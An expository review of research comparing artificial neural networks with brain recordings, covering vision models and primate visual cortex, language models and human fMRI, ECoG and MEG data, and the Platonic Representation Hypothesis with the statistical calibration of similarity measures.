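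One remedy is to run the regression in both directions. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) predicts neurons from units (forward score F) and units from neurons (reverse score R), and combines the two scores as 2FR/(F + R). A network with a forward score of 0.6 and a reverse score of 0.2 gets 0.3. This should penalise a network that predicts neurons well only because it has many patterns, most of them absent from the brain. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* instead limits how many units the regression may use for each neuron, which tests whether the relevant information is concentrated in a few units or spread over the whole layer.

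### Better recognition without a better match

For some years, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted IT better, as might be expected if a network that predicts neurons well also behaves like the animal they came from. But the 2018 paper that introduced *Brain-Score* reported that this relationship weakened once accuracy reached about 70% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

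Networks that classified images more accurately used to be better at predicting recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, but Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) reported in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that this trend had reversed. They first found the reversal in three sets of IT recordings on the Brain-Score platform, then tested 135 networks against separate recordings of 95 neurons in two monkeys. Each monkey saw only 14 photographs, but at many positions, which produced a map of the parts of each picture that drove each neuron. The most accurate networks predicted these maps less well than moderately accurate ones. One network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet did no better than another with 74.3%. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of the most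 accurate networks often responded to the background. Training networks on the image regions that people consider important removed the trade-off between classifying images accurately and predicting the recordings.

In the 2025 article, Linsley and colleagues extended the comparison to hundreds more networks, including newer ones. In Brain-Score's updated results, the match with IT improved as network accuracy rose to about 70%, where networks explained roughly half of the neural variance. Beyond that accuracy, the match declined. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on the team's version of ImageNet, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a 2019 network.

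These studies used networks that other people had trained, which differed in many ways at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained over 600 networks under controlled conditions and varied their size, architecture and training data. With more computing power, the average neural score levelled off at about 0.48 instead of declining. The networks kept becoming more like primates in which objects they confused with each other. The fitted curve for this measure eventually reaches a perfect score, but that is a long extrapolation, because halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computing power.

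*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) found the same levelling off in eight datasets, which included electrode recordings from monkeys as well as fMRI, electrical and magnetic recordings from people. The study's project page, *scaling brain models*, reports that more accurate networks still tend to match the brain better, although the most accurate ones match it about equally well. For vision networks in general, the evidence now favors a plateau over a decline, but Linsley and colleagues' result may still hold for particular recordings from IT. The pattern may also differ in V1, the earliest stage of visual processing in the cortex, since *Hand-Engineered Image-Computable Models Can Still Outperform DNNs in V1 Similarity* reports that hand-built models can still match V1 better than deep networks do.

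The largest gains in the 2026 study came from fitting the regression to more recordings, so a score can rise considerably without any change to the network.

Whether the curve is flat or falling, the neural score is a poor guide to which of two large networks behaves more like a person, because behaviour keeps improving after the score stops rising. Huang and colleagues showed that the score can also change while behaviour hardly does. They took the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard and altered its connections to raise or lower its ability to predict IT while keeping its outputs nearly the same. The score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719, a spread of 0.101, although the network kept the same answer for at least 94% of images. The scores of seven different architectures put through the same procedure had a spread of 0.074.

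Some of that range came from tuning the network to particular recordings. It shrank to 0.039 on images and recording sites that were not used in the search. Ordinary training would not optimize for either extreme. Even so, 0.039 is about half the spread between architectures, so a modest lead on the leaderboard is weak evidence of how a network behaves.

### Stimuli that fool only one of the two

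Researchers can also test a match by constructing inputs on which the network and people should disagree if they process them differently. A model metamer is an image or sound that produces nearly the same activity in a network as a natural one, but may look or sound quite different. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's activity at a chosen stage matched its activity for a photograph. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people are, people should still recognise in the resulting image what the photograph showed.

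Feather and colleagues tested ten vision networks, the first five of which ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 11th and 59th on a neural prediction benchmark at the time. In each of two experiments, just over 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognized metamers from early network stages well, but their accuracy fell to nearly chance for those from the latest stages. Many of these late-stage metamers looked like noise, yet the networks still classified them correctly. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people picked the word they heard from 793 options.

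A regression from a late stage of the network must predict almost the same neural response to the metamer as to the photograph, because its inputs are almost the same. If people see only noise in the metamer, the later parts of their visual system presumably respond differently to the two images. This is an inference, because Feather and colleagues measured recognition, not neural activity. If it is correct, a network can have a high brain score on photographs and still predict responses to some other images poorly.

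People still had trouble recognising the metamers of networks trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture. A network's metamers were easier for people to recognise if other networks could recognise them too, which suggests that each network is insensitive to some differences because of how that particular network works, not because the task requires it. Some changes to the networks made the metamers more recognisable without improving neural prediction, so the benchmark would have missed a real improvement in how closely the networks resembled people.

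Adversarial examples are the opposite kind of failure, in which a tiny change to an image, invisible to people, causes the network to give a different answer. One of Feather and colleagues' tests allowed each pixel to change by at most 4 steps on a brightness scale of 255. Training networks on such images can make them more robust. This training also made the metamers more recognisable, though still less so than natural images.

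The two failures have partly separate causes. Across 26 vision networks, robustness was correlated with how recognisable the metamers were (0.73), but mainly because adversarially trained networks did better on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two equally robust modified versions of AlexNet, one with a first stage modelled on V1 and the other with filters that reduced distortion when the network shrank its internal image. The second network's metamers were much more recognisable. The V1-like stage had made the first network more robust, but it did not bring the rest of that network's processing equally close to human vision.

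### Driving chosen neurons

The best evidence for these models comes from experiments that use the model's predictions to determine what an animal sees. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis* (2019), Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo fitted a network to recording sites in macaque V4. They then used the fitted model to design images that should make a chosen site fire as strongly as possible, or make one site fire while others stayed quiet. Many of the targeted sites fired more for these images than for natural ones. Control of whole populations was imperfect, but it partly worked even for sites that responded to overlapping parts of the image.

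This is a much harder test than predicting responses to another tenth of the same photographs. The synthetic images look unlike natural ones, and searching for extreme predictions tends to expose any weakness in the model. If the regression had only picked up accidental correlations in the original images, the designed images would probably not have produced the predicted responses. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) extends the approach by using a model to guide electrical stimulation of the brain.

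Controlling neurons in this way does not require the network to work as the brain does. Linsley and colleagues note that models trained directly on recordings from the mouse visual cortex, rather than on a task such as object recognition, have also allowed precise control of neurons. The V4 finding is compatible with the metamer results, because V4 is an intermediate area and the metamer results were worst at the networks' last stages. The V4 researchers also first had to fit their model to the recording sites they wanted to control.

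Prediction here also runs from the network to the brain, which is the direction a neuroscientist needs to design an experiment and perhaps one day a visual prosthesis. Someone who wants to know what an AI system will do needs to predict the network's behaviour from knowledge of brains or people. An image that drives a monkey's neuron as intended does not provide that prediction.

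## Language models and recordings of people reading and listening

A language model is a network trained on large amounts of text, usually to predict the next word from the words before it. Most are transformers, which compute a list of activities for each word in every layer and adjust it to the surrounding words. The word "shot" therefore produces different activity in a sentence about a camera than in one about a bar. Older systems such as GloVe give each word a single list of numbers, called a static word vector, which is the same in every sentence.

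Researchers score language models with the same kind of regression they use for vision networks, using the text that people read or heard during a recording. Unlike with isolated photographs, words come in a fixed order, neighbouring sentences tend to share a topic, and brain responses a few seconds apart resemble each other. These regularities can produce a high score even if the model has little in common with how people understand language.

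### The case for prediction

In the most cited study, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models with three sets of recordings. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026), which re-analysed the same recordings, summarises the original results. GPT2-XL, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, predicted the recordings best, and in one dataset it accounted for 100% of the variance that was not noise. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to predict the recordings better. Untrained transformers, whose connections were random, did surprisingly well too. Schrimpf's group took the first two results as evidence that prediction fundamentally shapes how people understand language, and the third as a sign that the transformer architecture itself might be somewhat brain-like.

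In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used electrodes to record directly from the brains of nine people with epilepsy who were listening to a 30-minute podcast. Another 50 people guessed each next word in the transcript and were right 28% of the time on average. GPT-2 tended to give a high probability to the words that people found easy to guess (a correlation of 0.79).

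In the recordings, a word's static vector predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began. About 400 milliseconds after it began, brain activity was higher if GPT-2 had given the word a low probability. GPT-2's context-dependent activity predicted the recordings better than static vectors did. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that brains and language models both predict the next word, register when the prediction is wrong, and represent words in context. They did not think the two process words by the same internal mechanism.

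*Long-range and hierarchical language predictions in brains and algorithms* (2021) had already reported that fMRI scores rose when the regression also included representations of upcoming words, with the largest gain at a distance of eight words. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) still repeats the near-perfect score and the three shared principles, although it also cites a warning against reading the scores as evidence of prediction.

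### Answers that leak from neighbouring sentences

Schrimpf's group chose its test data at random. When people read four-sentence passages, a random split will often put a passage's second sentence in the test set and its first and third in the training set. Brain responses to sentences read seconds apart are similar, partly for reasons unrelated to the text, so the training data nearly contain the response that the regression is tested on predicting.

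Hadidi and colleagues measured the size of this leak with a baseline that contains no words. It gives each passage its own set of numbers, and the only rule is that nearby sentences in a passage get similar ones. With random splits, this baseline did about as well as GPT2-XL or better in all three datasets. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories instead, the baseline scored zero because nothing in it connects one passage to another. GPT2-XL's score fell but stayed above zero.

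The change also affected comparisons between models. Schrimpf's group had found that left-to-right transformers like GPT-2 matched the brain best, but this advantage was no longer consistent. Better next-word prediction correlated with a better brain match only if the comparison included static word vectors, which are poor at both. Among models that use context, the correlation was not significant in any of the three datasets.

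This removes much of the original support for the prediction account, but other recordings may still support it. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies of other datasets, and only one used random splits. Studies with larger samples and longer stories often still find that models that predict the next word better score higher. Hadidi and colleagues describe that literature as mixed but leaning positive.

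### Length, position and word meaning

Preventing the leak doesn't rule out some simpler explanations. Brain activity can depend on how many words a sentence has and where it comes in a passage, and a transformer's activity contains information about both, even before training. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the same group, explains how. Units in GPT-2 apply a function that turns inputs centred on zero into outputs with a positive average, so if researchers add up the activity for all the words in a sentence, the total grows with the sentence's length. GPT-2 also adds a fixed pattern to its input for each position in the text, so sentences at the same position end up with similar activity, even if the patterns are random.

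To find out how much of a language model's score such features can recover, the group fitted regressions with the simple features, with the language model, and with both. The share recovered is

1 − (R²(both) − R²(simple)) / R²(model),

where R² is the fraction of variance explained in held-out recordings. If the model alone explains 4% of the variance, the simple features 3%, and both together 4%, the model adds one percentage point to the simple features. They therefore recover 1 − 1/4, or 75%, of its score. Hadidi and colleagues report these shares for GPT2-XL:

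| Recordings | Recovered by closeness in time, random splits | Recovered by simple features, whole units held out |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, 10 people reading short passages | over 80% | over 85% (position, sentence length, GloVe) |
| Electrodes, 5 people reading single sentences | over 50% | over 80% (word position) |
| fMRI, 5 people listening to stories | nearly 100% | nearly 100% (position, word rate) |

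The last row means little because Feghhi and colleagues found that GPT2-XL predicted the story recordings no better than chance when whole stories were held out. In the other two datasets, adding GPT2-XL to the simple features significantly improved prediction for about 3.4% of voxels and 4.7% of electrodes. For an untrained GPT2-XL, position and word rate accounted for over 98% of the score in all three datasets, which weakens the case that the architecture is brain-like.

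Feghhi and colleagues added features one group at a time in the two experiments that make up the passage dataset. Sentence length and position recovered 39% of GPT2-XL's score in one experiment and 61% in the other. Adding static word vectors raised these figures to 81% and 90%. They rose to 90% and 98% with the addition of a representation of sentence structure and separate vectors for different senses of a word, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device.

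These percentages depend on the order in which features are added, because earlier features get the credit for anything they share with later ones. A feature such as position is also not always a nuisance. In the single-sentence recordings, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning of the sentence, so word position may stand in for comprehension. These datasets are also small, which puts large models at a disadvantage in the regression. The results show that the recordings are not enough to distinguish between the rival explanations, so they cannot support the strongest one.

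### Rich features without a shared goal

Even a correlation that survives these controls would not show that the brain's goal is to predict words. Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, used fMRI recordings of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. Across 97 representations from various language systems, the ones better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, with a correlation of 0.847.

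Antonello and Huth then scored each representation on how well it could be converted into the others, as a measure of how much generally useful information about language it contains. This score had a correlation of 0.864 with the brain scores. A representation's usefulness for reproducing the activity of a system that translates English into German also correlated with the brain scores, at 0.780. None of the listeners spoke fluent German, so this second correlation is unlikely to mean that their brains were translating the podcasts. Antonello and Huth suggest that predicting words is one of many ways to discover features of language that are useful for almost any task, including predicting brain activity.

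A comparison of layers supports the same conclusion. In GPT-2 Small, the twelfth and last layer is the best at predicting the next word, but the ninth predicted the recordings better, and the twelfth explained nothing in them that the ninth did not. Someone who thinks the brain predicts language could reply that it predicts something more abstract than words, or that it needs features like those in the ninth layer in order to predict. Antonello and Huth find the first reply plausible but too vague to test. They claim only that these scores are no evidence that the brain predicts, not that it doesn't.

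### Brain activity before a word begins

Brain activity that appears to anticipate a word is more direct evidence only if it isn't a response to earlier words. The words before "tree" are often words like "pine", so the vector for "tree" contains information about what the listener has just heard. A regression could use that information to predict the brain's response to the earlier word.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. They used recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. They first reproduced two of Goldstein's results: a word's vector predicted brain activity before the word began, and did so better for predictable words.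 They then replaced the brain recordings with the sound of the speech, which cannot reflect a listener's predictions, and found both effects again, including with Goldstein's own podcast. The effects remained after the researchers removed from each vector whatever the previous word's vector could predict.

In a second dataset, from 27 people listening to computer-generated speech, the advantage for predictable words was missing from both the sound and the brain recordings. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) likewise concluded, from MEG and electrode recordings, that early scores do not reflect the brain activating a word in advance.

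Goldstein and colleagues also argued that early activity matched the word GPT-2 predicted even when a different word followed. The same objection seems to apply, because GPT-2 computes its prediction from the preceding words, so the prediction is related to those words whether or not the listener makes it too. Schönmann and colleagues still think it likely that people predict language, because brain responses and reading times after a word begins vary with how predictable the word was.

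### Four tests that no model passed

Jia (2026) argues in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* that a prediction score alone should never count as alignment. The paper re-analyses recordings of people following natural speech from three main sources: Brain Treebank (10 people), Podcast ECoG (9) and MEG-MASC (11). It covers six small models, from DistilGPT-2 to Qwen3-1.7B, and sets four tests.

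- The model must predict held-out recordings better than simple features do, and better than sham versions of itself, such as its own activity shifted in time or computed from shuffled words.
- Its pattern of similarity to different recording sites must resemble the pattern found between the sites themselves, again more closely than the shams do.
- Removing one candidate mechanism from the model's features, such as sensitivity to sentence boundaries, must harm the prediction of matching brain signals more than others.
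- The scores must come reasonably close to the agreement between brain recordings.

In the final table, none of the 146 combinations passed any of the four tests. A looser analysis would have found many successes, such as the 196 of 414 comparisons in which the model beat the simple features, but a sham version did at least as well in each of those. Jia also checked that the tests could be passed. An artificial signal planted in simulated data passed all four, and in Brain Treebank, one recording run resembled another closely enough to pass the second test in 744 of 864 comparisons.

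The result of zero out of 146 is weaker evidence against a shared representation than it looks. Only 35 of the 414 raw prediction scores were above zero, so in most cases the models did not predict the recordings at all, and there was no match for a control to explain. In at least 161 of the 196 apparent successes, the model beat the simple features only because they did even worse. MEG-MASC supplied 134 of the 146 combinations. No real brain recording had to pass all four tests, so it is unclear whether one person's brain would count as aligned with another's. Jia acknowledges that the shams can absorb real language-related structure and that larger models might do better. The sham comparison is worth adopting, because a model's activity at the wrong moment often predicted the recordings as well as its activity at the right one.

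### One story in three languages

*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, 35 in Mandarin and 28 in French. Each recording lasted over an hour and a half, in nine runs, and the researchers always tested the regression on a complete run that they had not used to fit it. Their main model, multilingual BERT, has 12 layers and was trained to fill in missing words from the context on both sides.

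The model predicted activity across much of the brain, and largely in the same regions for all three languages. But the correlation between predicted and actual activity was low, peaking at 0.038 when averaged over large brain networks. The best-predicted region was the primary auditory cortex, which suggests that the sound or pace of the narration may have contributed to the correlation.

Yang and colleagues then tested several explanations of the match. One was that the model's layers correspond to successive stages of processing in the brain, in which case early layers should best predict sensory regions and later layers should best predict regions that process meaning. They found no such progression, and the pattern of which layer best predicted each region differed between languages. In most regions, most pairs of layers did not differ significantly in how well they predicted brain activity.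 GPT-2 gave a similar result in English. A larger model, Mistral, showed clearer differences between layers but no simple progression.

They also compared the layers' surprisal and intrinsic dimensionality. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the word that actually occurs, so a layer with low average surprisal predicts well. Intrinsic dimensionality is similar to effective dimension, but researchers estimate it from the distances between each word and its two nearest neighbours. Surprisal fell from layer to layer, with a sharp drop at the end, while intrinsic dimensionality peaked at the tenth layer. The brain scores followed neither curve. The paper calls the brain-score curve U-shaped but also says the middle layers performed best. Under either description, the brain scores change direction across the layers, whereas surprisal only falls.

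This is weak evidence against both quantities as explanations of why some layers match better than others, because the layers' scores differed so little that there was not much to explain.

Static word vectors from a system called FastText predicted the recordings at least as well as BERT's last layer. FastText and BERT differ in training as well as in their use of context, so Yang and colleagues also compared BERT's last layer with its context-free input, using the English recordings. The last layer explained something that the input did not in 46 of 416 regions, and there were no regions where the input explained something that the last layer did not. BERT received only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average, and the story is simple, so these results may understate how much context matters.

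### What the simple features leave over

The best evidence that brains and language models share more than word meaning comes from changing a word's context while keeping the word the same. Goldstein and colleagues swapped GPT-2's activity for one occurrence of "monkey" in the podcast with its activity for another, and did the same for other repeated words. The scores dropped substantially. When they averaged the activity over all occurrences of each word, the scores fell to the level of static vectors. Because the words stayed the same, neither their meaning in isolation nor their length can explain the drops.

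Part of the match could still come from carry-over, because the brain is still responding to earlier words when a new one arrives, and GPT-2's activity also contains traces of those words. Goldstein and colleagues addressed this by stringing together the static vectors of the ten preceding words. This helped, but the combined vectors still did worse than GPT-2 for activity before the word began, which suggests that the way GPT-2 combines words captures something extra. *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction* (2022) also concluded, from fMRI and models based on GPT-2, that neither next-word prediction nor information about single words fully explains the match.

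Other results make it harder to dismiss the match as a side effect of flexible regression. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) found that the match remained after reducing the number of dimensions and using different similarity measures. Models trained on human language showed the match, but similar transformers trained on other data did not. The study also found that information about position was key to the scores, so position remains a confounder even though the match is specific to human language.

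Some evidence also suggests that language models and brains process language in a similar order. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) found that later layers of several models corresponded to later brain responses around the start of each word. Models with a clearer ordering also had higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.54). Later layers carry more information about the next word, which the listener hears a moment later, so some ordering could arise without any shared stages. But the ordering held independently of how predictable the words were, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. Yang's failure to find a progression across brain regions does not contradict this result, because fMRI is too slow to show such timing differences.

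On current evidence, the information that language models and brains both represent is mostly word meaning and, to a lesser extent, how context changes or adds to it. They may also process language in similar stages, but this is much less certain.

### Information, geometry and mechanism

A match between a language model and brain recordings supports the claim that a weighted sum of the model's activity carries some of the information a person's brain registers about the meaning of words and their context. This claim is fairly secure because it holds across several languages and kinds of recording, but it is modest because static word vectors carry much of the same information.

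The scores are much weaker evidence about geometry. Yang and colleagues used CKA to compare BERT's layers and found that layers further apart were less alike. But the layers' brain scores were similar, so layers with different geometries can match the brain about equally well.

On mechanism, researchers do not even agree about which layers match best. Antonello and Huth found a peak 60% to 80% of the way through GPT-2, Yang and colleagues found little difference between layers, and *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports scores that rise steadily with depth in GPT-type models. The ordering in time is the most promising evidence of a shared mechanism, but it is still a correlation. Jia's third test comes closer to an experiment, but it removes features only from the regression's input, not from the language model or the brain, so it cannot show whether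 either needs those features to understand a sentence.

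## The claim that models converge on one representation

Brains and language models may represent word meanings in similar ways because the structure of the world allows few good ways to represent them. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed an explanation of this kind for AI models in general, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If they are right, systems that learn enough about the world will represent it in much the same way, and models should match brains better as they improve. Some alignment researchers also hope such models would share the "natural abstractions" that human values depend on.

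### The hypothesis and its evidence

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their architectures, training objectives and kinds of data differ. "Reality" here means the joint distribution of events in the world, or how likely events are to occur, alone and together. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real objects only from their shadows on a wall. In the analogy, the shadows are the training data. A photograph and a caption are two projections of the same event, and a model that learns from enough of either could recover something about the event itself.

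The convergence claim has two parts that need separate evidence. The first is that capable models represent the world in similar ways, and the second is that their shared representation is a model of reality. The first could be true without the second, for instance if all the models had learned the same quirks of internet data.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with different architectures, training objectives and data. They grouped the models by how many of a standard set of visual tasks each could solve, then used mutual nearest neighbours to measure how similar the representations were within each group. The most capable models were more alike than the weakest ones.

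They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models images from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. They again measured mutual nearest neighbours, this time by checking how many of an image's ten closest images in the vision model corresponded to its caption's ten closest captions in the language model. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that were closer to DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

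However, the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

### Why models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards convergence. The first is the number of tasks, because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. The second is capacity. Two small networks may each learn a different approximation to the best solution, whereas two large ones are more likely to reach it. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to favour simple fits, and Huh and colleagues think this bias gets stronger as networks get larger.

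They also give a mathematical argument about what the models might converge on. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Under their assumptions, the best network of this kind gives observations a and b a similarity (the inner product of their activities) of

log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant.

P(a) is how often a occurs in general, and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If waves appear in 1% of all moments but in 50% of those near a beach, the ratio P(a | b) / P(a) is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. If waves and beaches were unrelated, the ratio would be 1 and the logarithm zero.

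Suppose that every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and that no two events share a picture or a sentence. The pictures then occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences do. If a vision network and a language network both reached the optimum, their similarities would therefore be the same, up to the constant. Huh and colleagues partially checked this on real data. They calculated similarities between colours from how often the colours occur together in images, and compared them with similarities from language models. Both roughly matched the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

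Most pictures and sentences do not correspond so neatly. Words can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can't easily express a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues therefore expect models trained on two kinds of data to become only as similar as the shared information allows. Consistent with this, more detailed captions gave higher scores. They also give reasons for caution about the trend. Robotics has not shown the same convergence, specialised systems may never converge, and AI researchers may prefer designs that resemble human thinking or suit the available hardware.

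Huh and colleagues argue that the convergence includes brains because brains, like the models, must extract the structure behind images, sounds and text. Evolution also shaped human vision for tasks that engineers now train networks to do, such as classifying scenes and separating objects from their surroundings. As evidence, they cite earlier comparisons between networks and brains rather than new recordings.

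### Scores that unrelated networks would get

A similarity score should be compared with a baseline, the score that unrelated representations would get. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that for CKA and several other measures, this baseline is well above zero and rises with network size. Larger models are usually more capable, so raw scores could rise with capability even if the models were not becoming more alike.

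The effect of width, the number of units in a layer, follows from the formula for CKA. Let X and Y be tables of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, each with n rows for inputs and d columns for units. Each entry of YᵀX adds up n random products. These partly cancel, but the square of the sum is still n on average, and there are d² entries, so ‖YᵀX‖² is about nd². In XᵀX, the d diagonal entries are about n each and the others behave like those of YᵀX, so ‖XᵀX‖² is about dn² + d²n. The same is true of YᵀY. Dividing gives

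CKA ≈ nd² / (dn² + d²n) = (d/n) / (1 + d/n).

The image-caption comparison used 1,024 pairs. With that many inputs, two layers of 768 units would have a CKA score of about 0.43 even if they had nothing in common, and two layers of 4,096 units would score 0.80. These figures assume isotropic noise, which varies equally in all directions. Activity in real networks is usually concentrated in fewer directions, which lowers this baseline, but the baseline still tends to rise with width. Gröger and colleagues proved that even when two simulated representations share a fixed amount of signal, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true similarity.

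Mutual nearest neighbours hardly has this problem. Two random sets of 10 from the other 1,023 inputs share about 0.1 members on average, or 1% of each set, so the chance score is about 0.01 at any width. The highest score in the image-caption comparison was far above that. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) also stayed near zero for unrelated noise in Gröger and colleagues' simulations, unlike the other global measures they tested.

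The number of layers matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. They do this because nobody knows in advance which layers correspond. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, and two 32-layer models have 1,024. If the scores were independent draws from a bell curve, the best of 144 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,024 about 3.2. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real effect is smaller, but deeper models still have an advantage. Brain benchmarks that select each model's best layer have the same problem.

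### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeating the whole analysis on mismatched data.

1. Compute the score as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, using the same shuffle in every layer, and compute the score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Find a threshold τ that scores from shuffled data exceed at most 5% of the time.
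4. Convert the original score s to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to zero if the result is negative.

For example, a raw CKA of 0.65 with a threshold of 0.60 falls to 0.125, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 falls only to 0.14.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original comparison. For each measure, they calculated how strongly the score correlated with the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

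| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | all pairwise similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | the same, with a correction for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | how closely the points coincide after rotation (DINOv2 models only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | each input's 10 closest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
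| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | each input's 100 closest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs still matched better than chance on both the local and the global measures, but the tendency for global similarity to grow with capability mostly disappeared. A correlation of 0.45 remained, though the unbiased version of CKA suggests that it may not reflect convergence.

Gröger and colleagues also tested a version of CKA that responds mainly to pairs of nearby inputs, and it showed no match after calibration. The models increasingly agreed on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, according to which models converge only on local neighbourhood relationships. This claim is weaker than the Platonic one, because identical geometry implies identical neighbours but not the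 reverse.

### Local or global, neighbours or distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and uses them. The study tested the missing combinations, local measures that use distances and global measures that ignore them, on 204 pairs of vision and language models with the same calibration.

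As a global measure without distances, they used the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points, and it has 1,023 links for 1,024 inputs. This score rose with capability in much the same way as the neighbour score, and the two were almost perfectly correlated across the 204 pairs (0.968).

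They then made both measures sensitive to distance. Each shared link or neighbour counted only in proportion to

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ),

where D_A and D_B are the distances in the two models, after rescaling, and τ (here unrelated to the threshold above) sets the tolerance. If the distances differ by 10%, the pair keeps about 91% of its weight at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost nothing at τ = 0.01. Averaged over the models, the local score fell to 39% of its original value at τ = 0.1 and to 6% at τ = 0.01. The global score fell to 35% and 5.5%. Stricter requirements are bound to lower the scores, so the more informative result is that the scores also rose less with model capability. The same thing happened with video and text.

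You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them. The finding about distances is well supported. The finding about which items are related is less secure, because the measure of global structure is a minimum spanning tree, which always contains the link between each point and its nearest neighbour. At least half of the tree's links are therefore local, which helps to explain the near-perfect correlation. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure.

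*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) places the competing criteria for agreement in a lattice, a mathematical ordering. The Platonic hypothesis is that models agree at the top of the lattice, but the evidence for it comes from neighbour overlap, which is near the bottom.

### Larger collections and better captions

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarser than it sounds. In a collection of 1,024 images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be another car of any kind, because there is nothing closer. In a collection of millions, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two models no longer agree, although both matches are reasonable.

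Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured this effect with the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The score for ten neighbours was 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs and 0.008 with 15 million. Agreement between two models of the same kind, such as two vision models, remained stable as the collection grew. The score for vision and language also remained stable when the neighbourhood was defined as the closest 1% of items, but 1% of 15 million is 150,000 items, which is too many to measure local agreement. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the items within each category differently. If they are right, the "local" agreement that survived calibration was itself coarse.

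They also found that the match with vision stopped improving for recent language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, trace this partly to the captions. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, a newer vision model. On the short, noisy Wikipedia captions, a language model's score on a general knowledge test correlated with its match with vision at 0.46. The correlation was 0.66 on detailed captions written by people, and still 0.59 after another model shortened these captions to a tenth of their length. How clean and informative the captions are therefore seems to matter more than how long they are.

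The match was also related to performance on science questions (0.73), but not significantly to performance on mathematics problems. Huh and colleagues had reported a link with mathematics among older models. Herbst and colleagues suggest that the match tracks knowledge about the world, which images and text share, rather than general capability.

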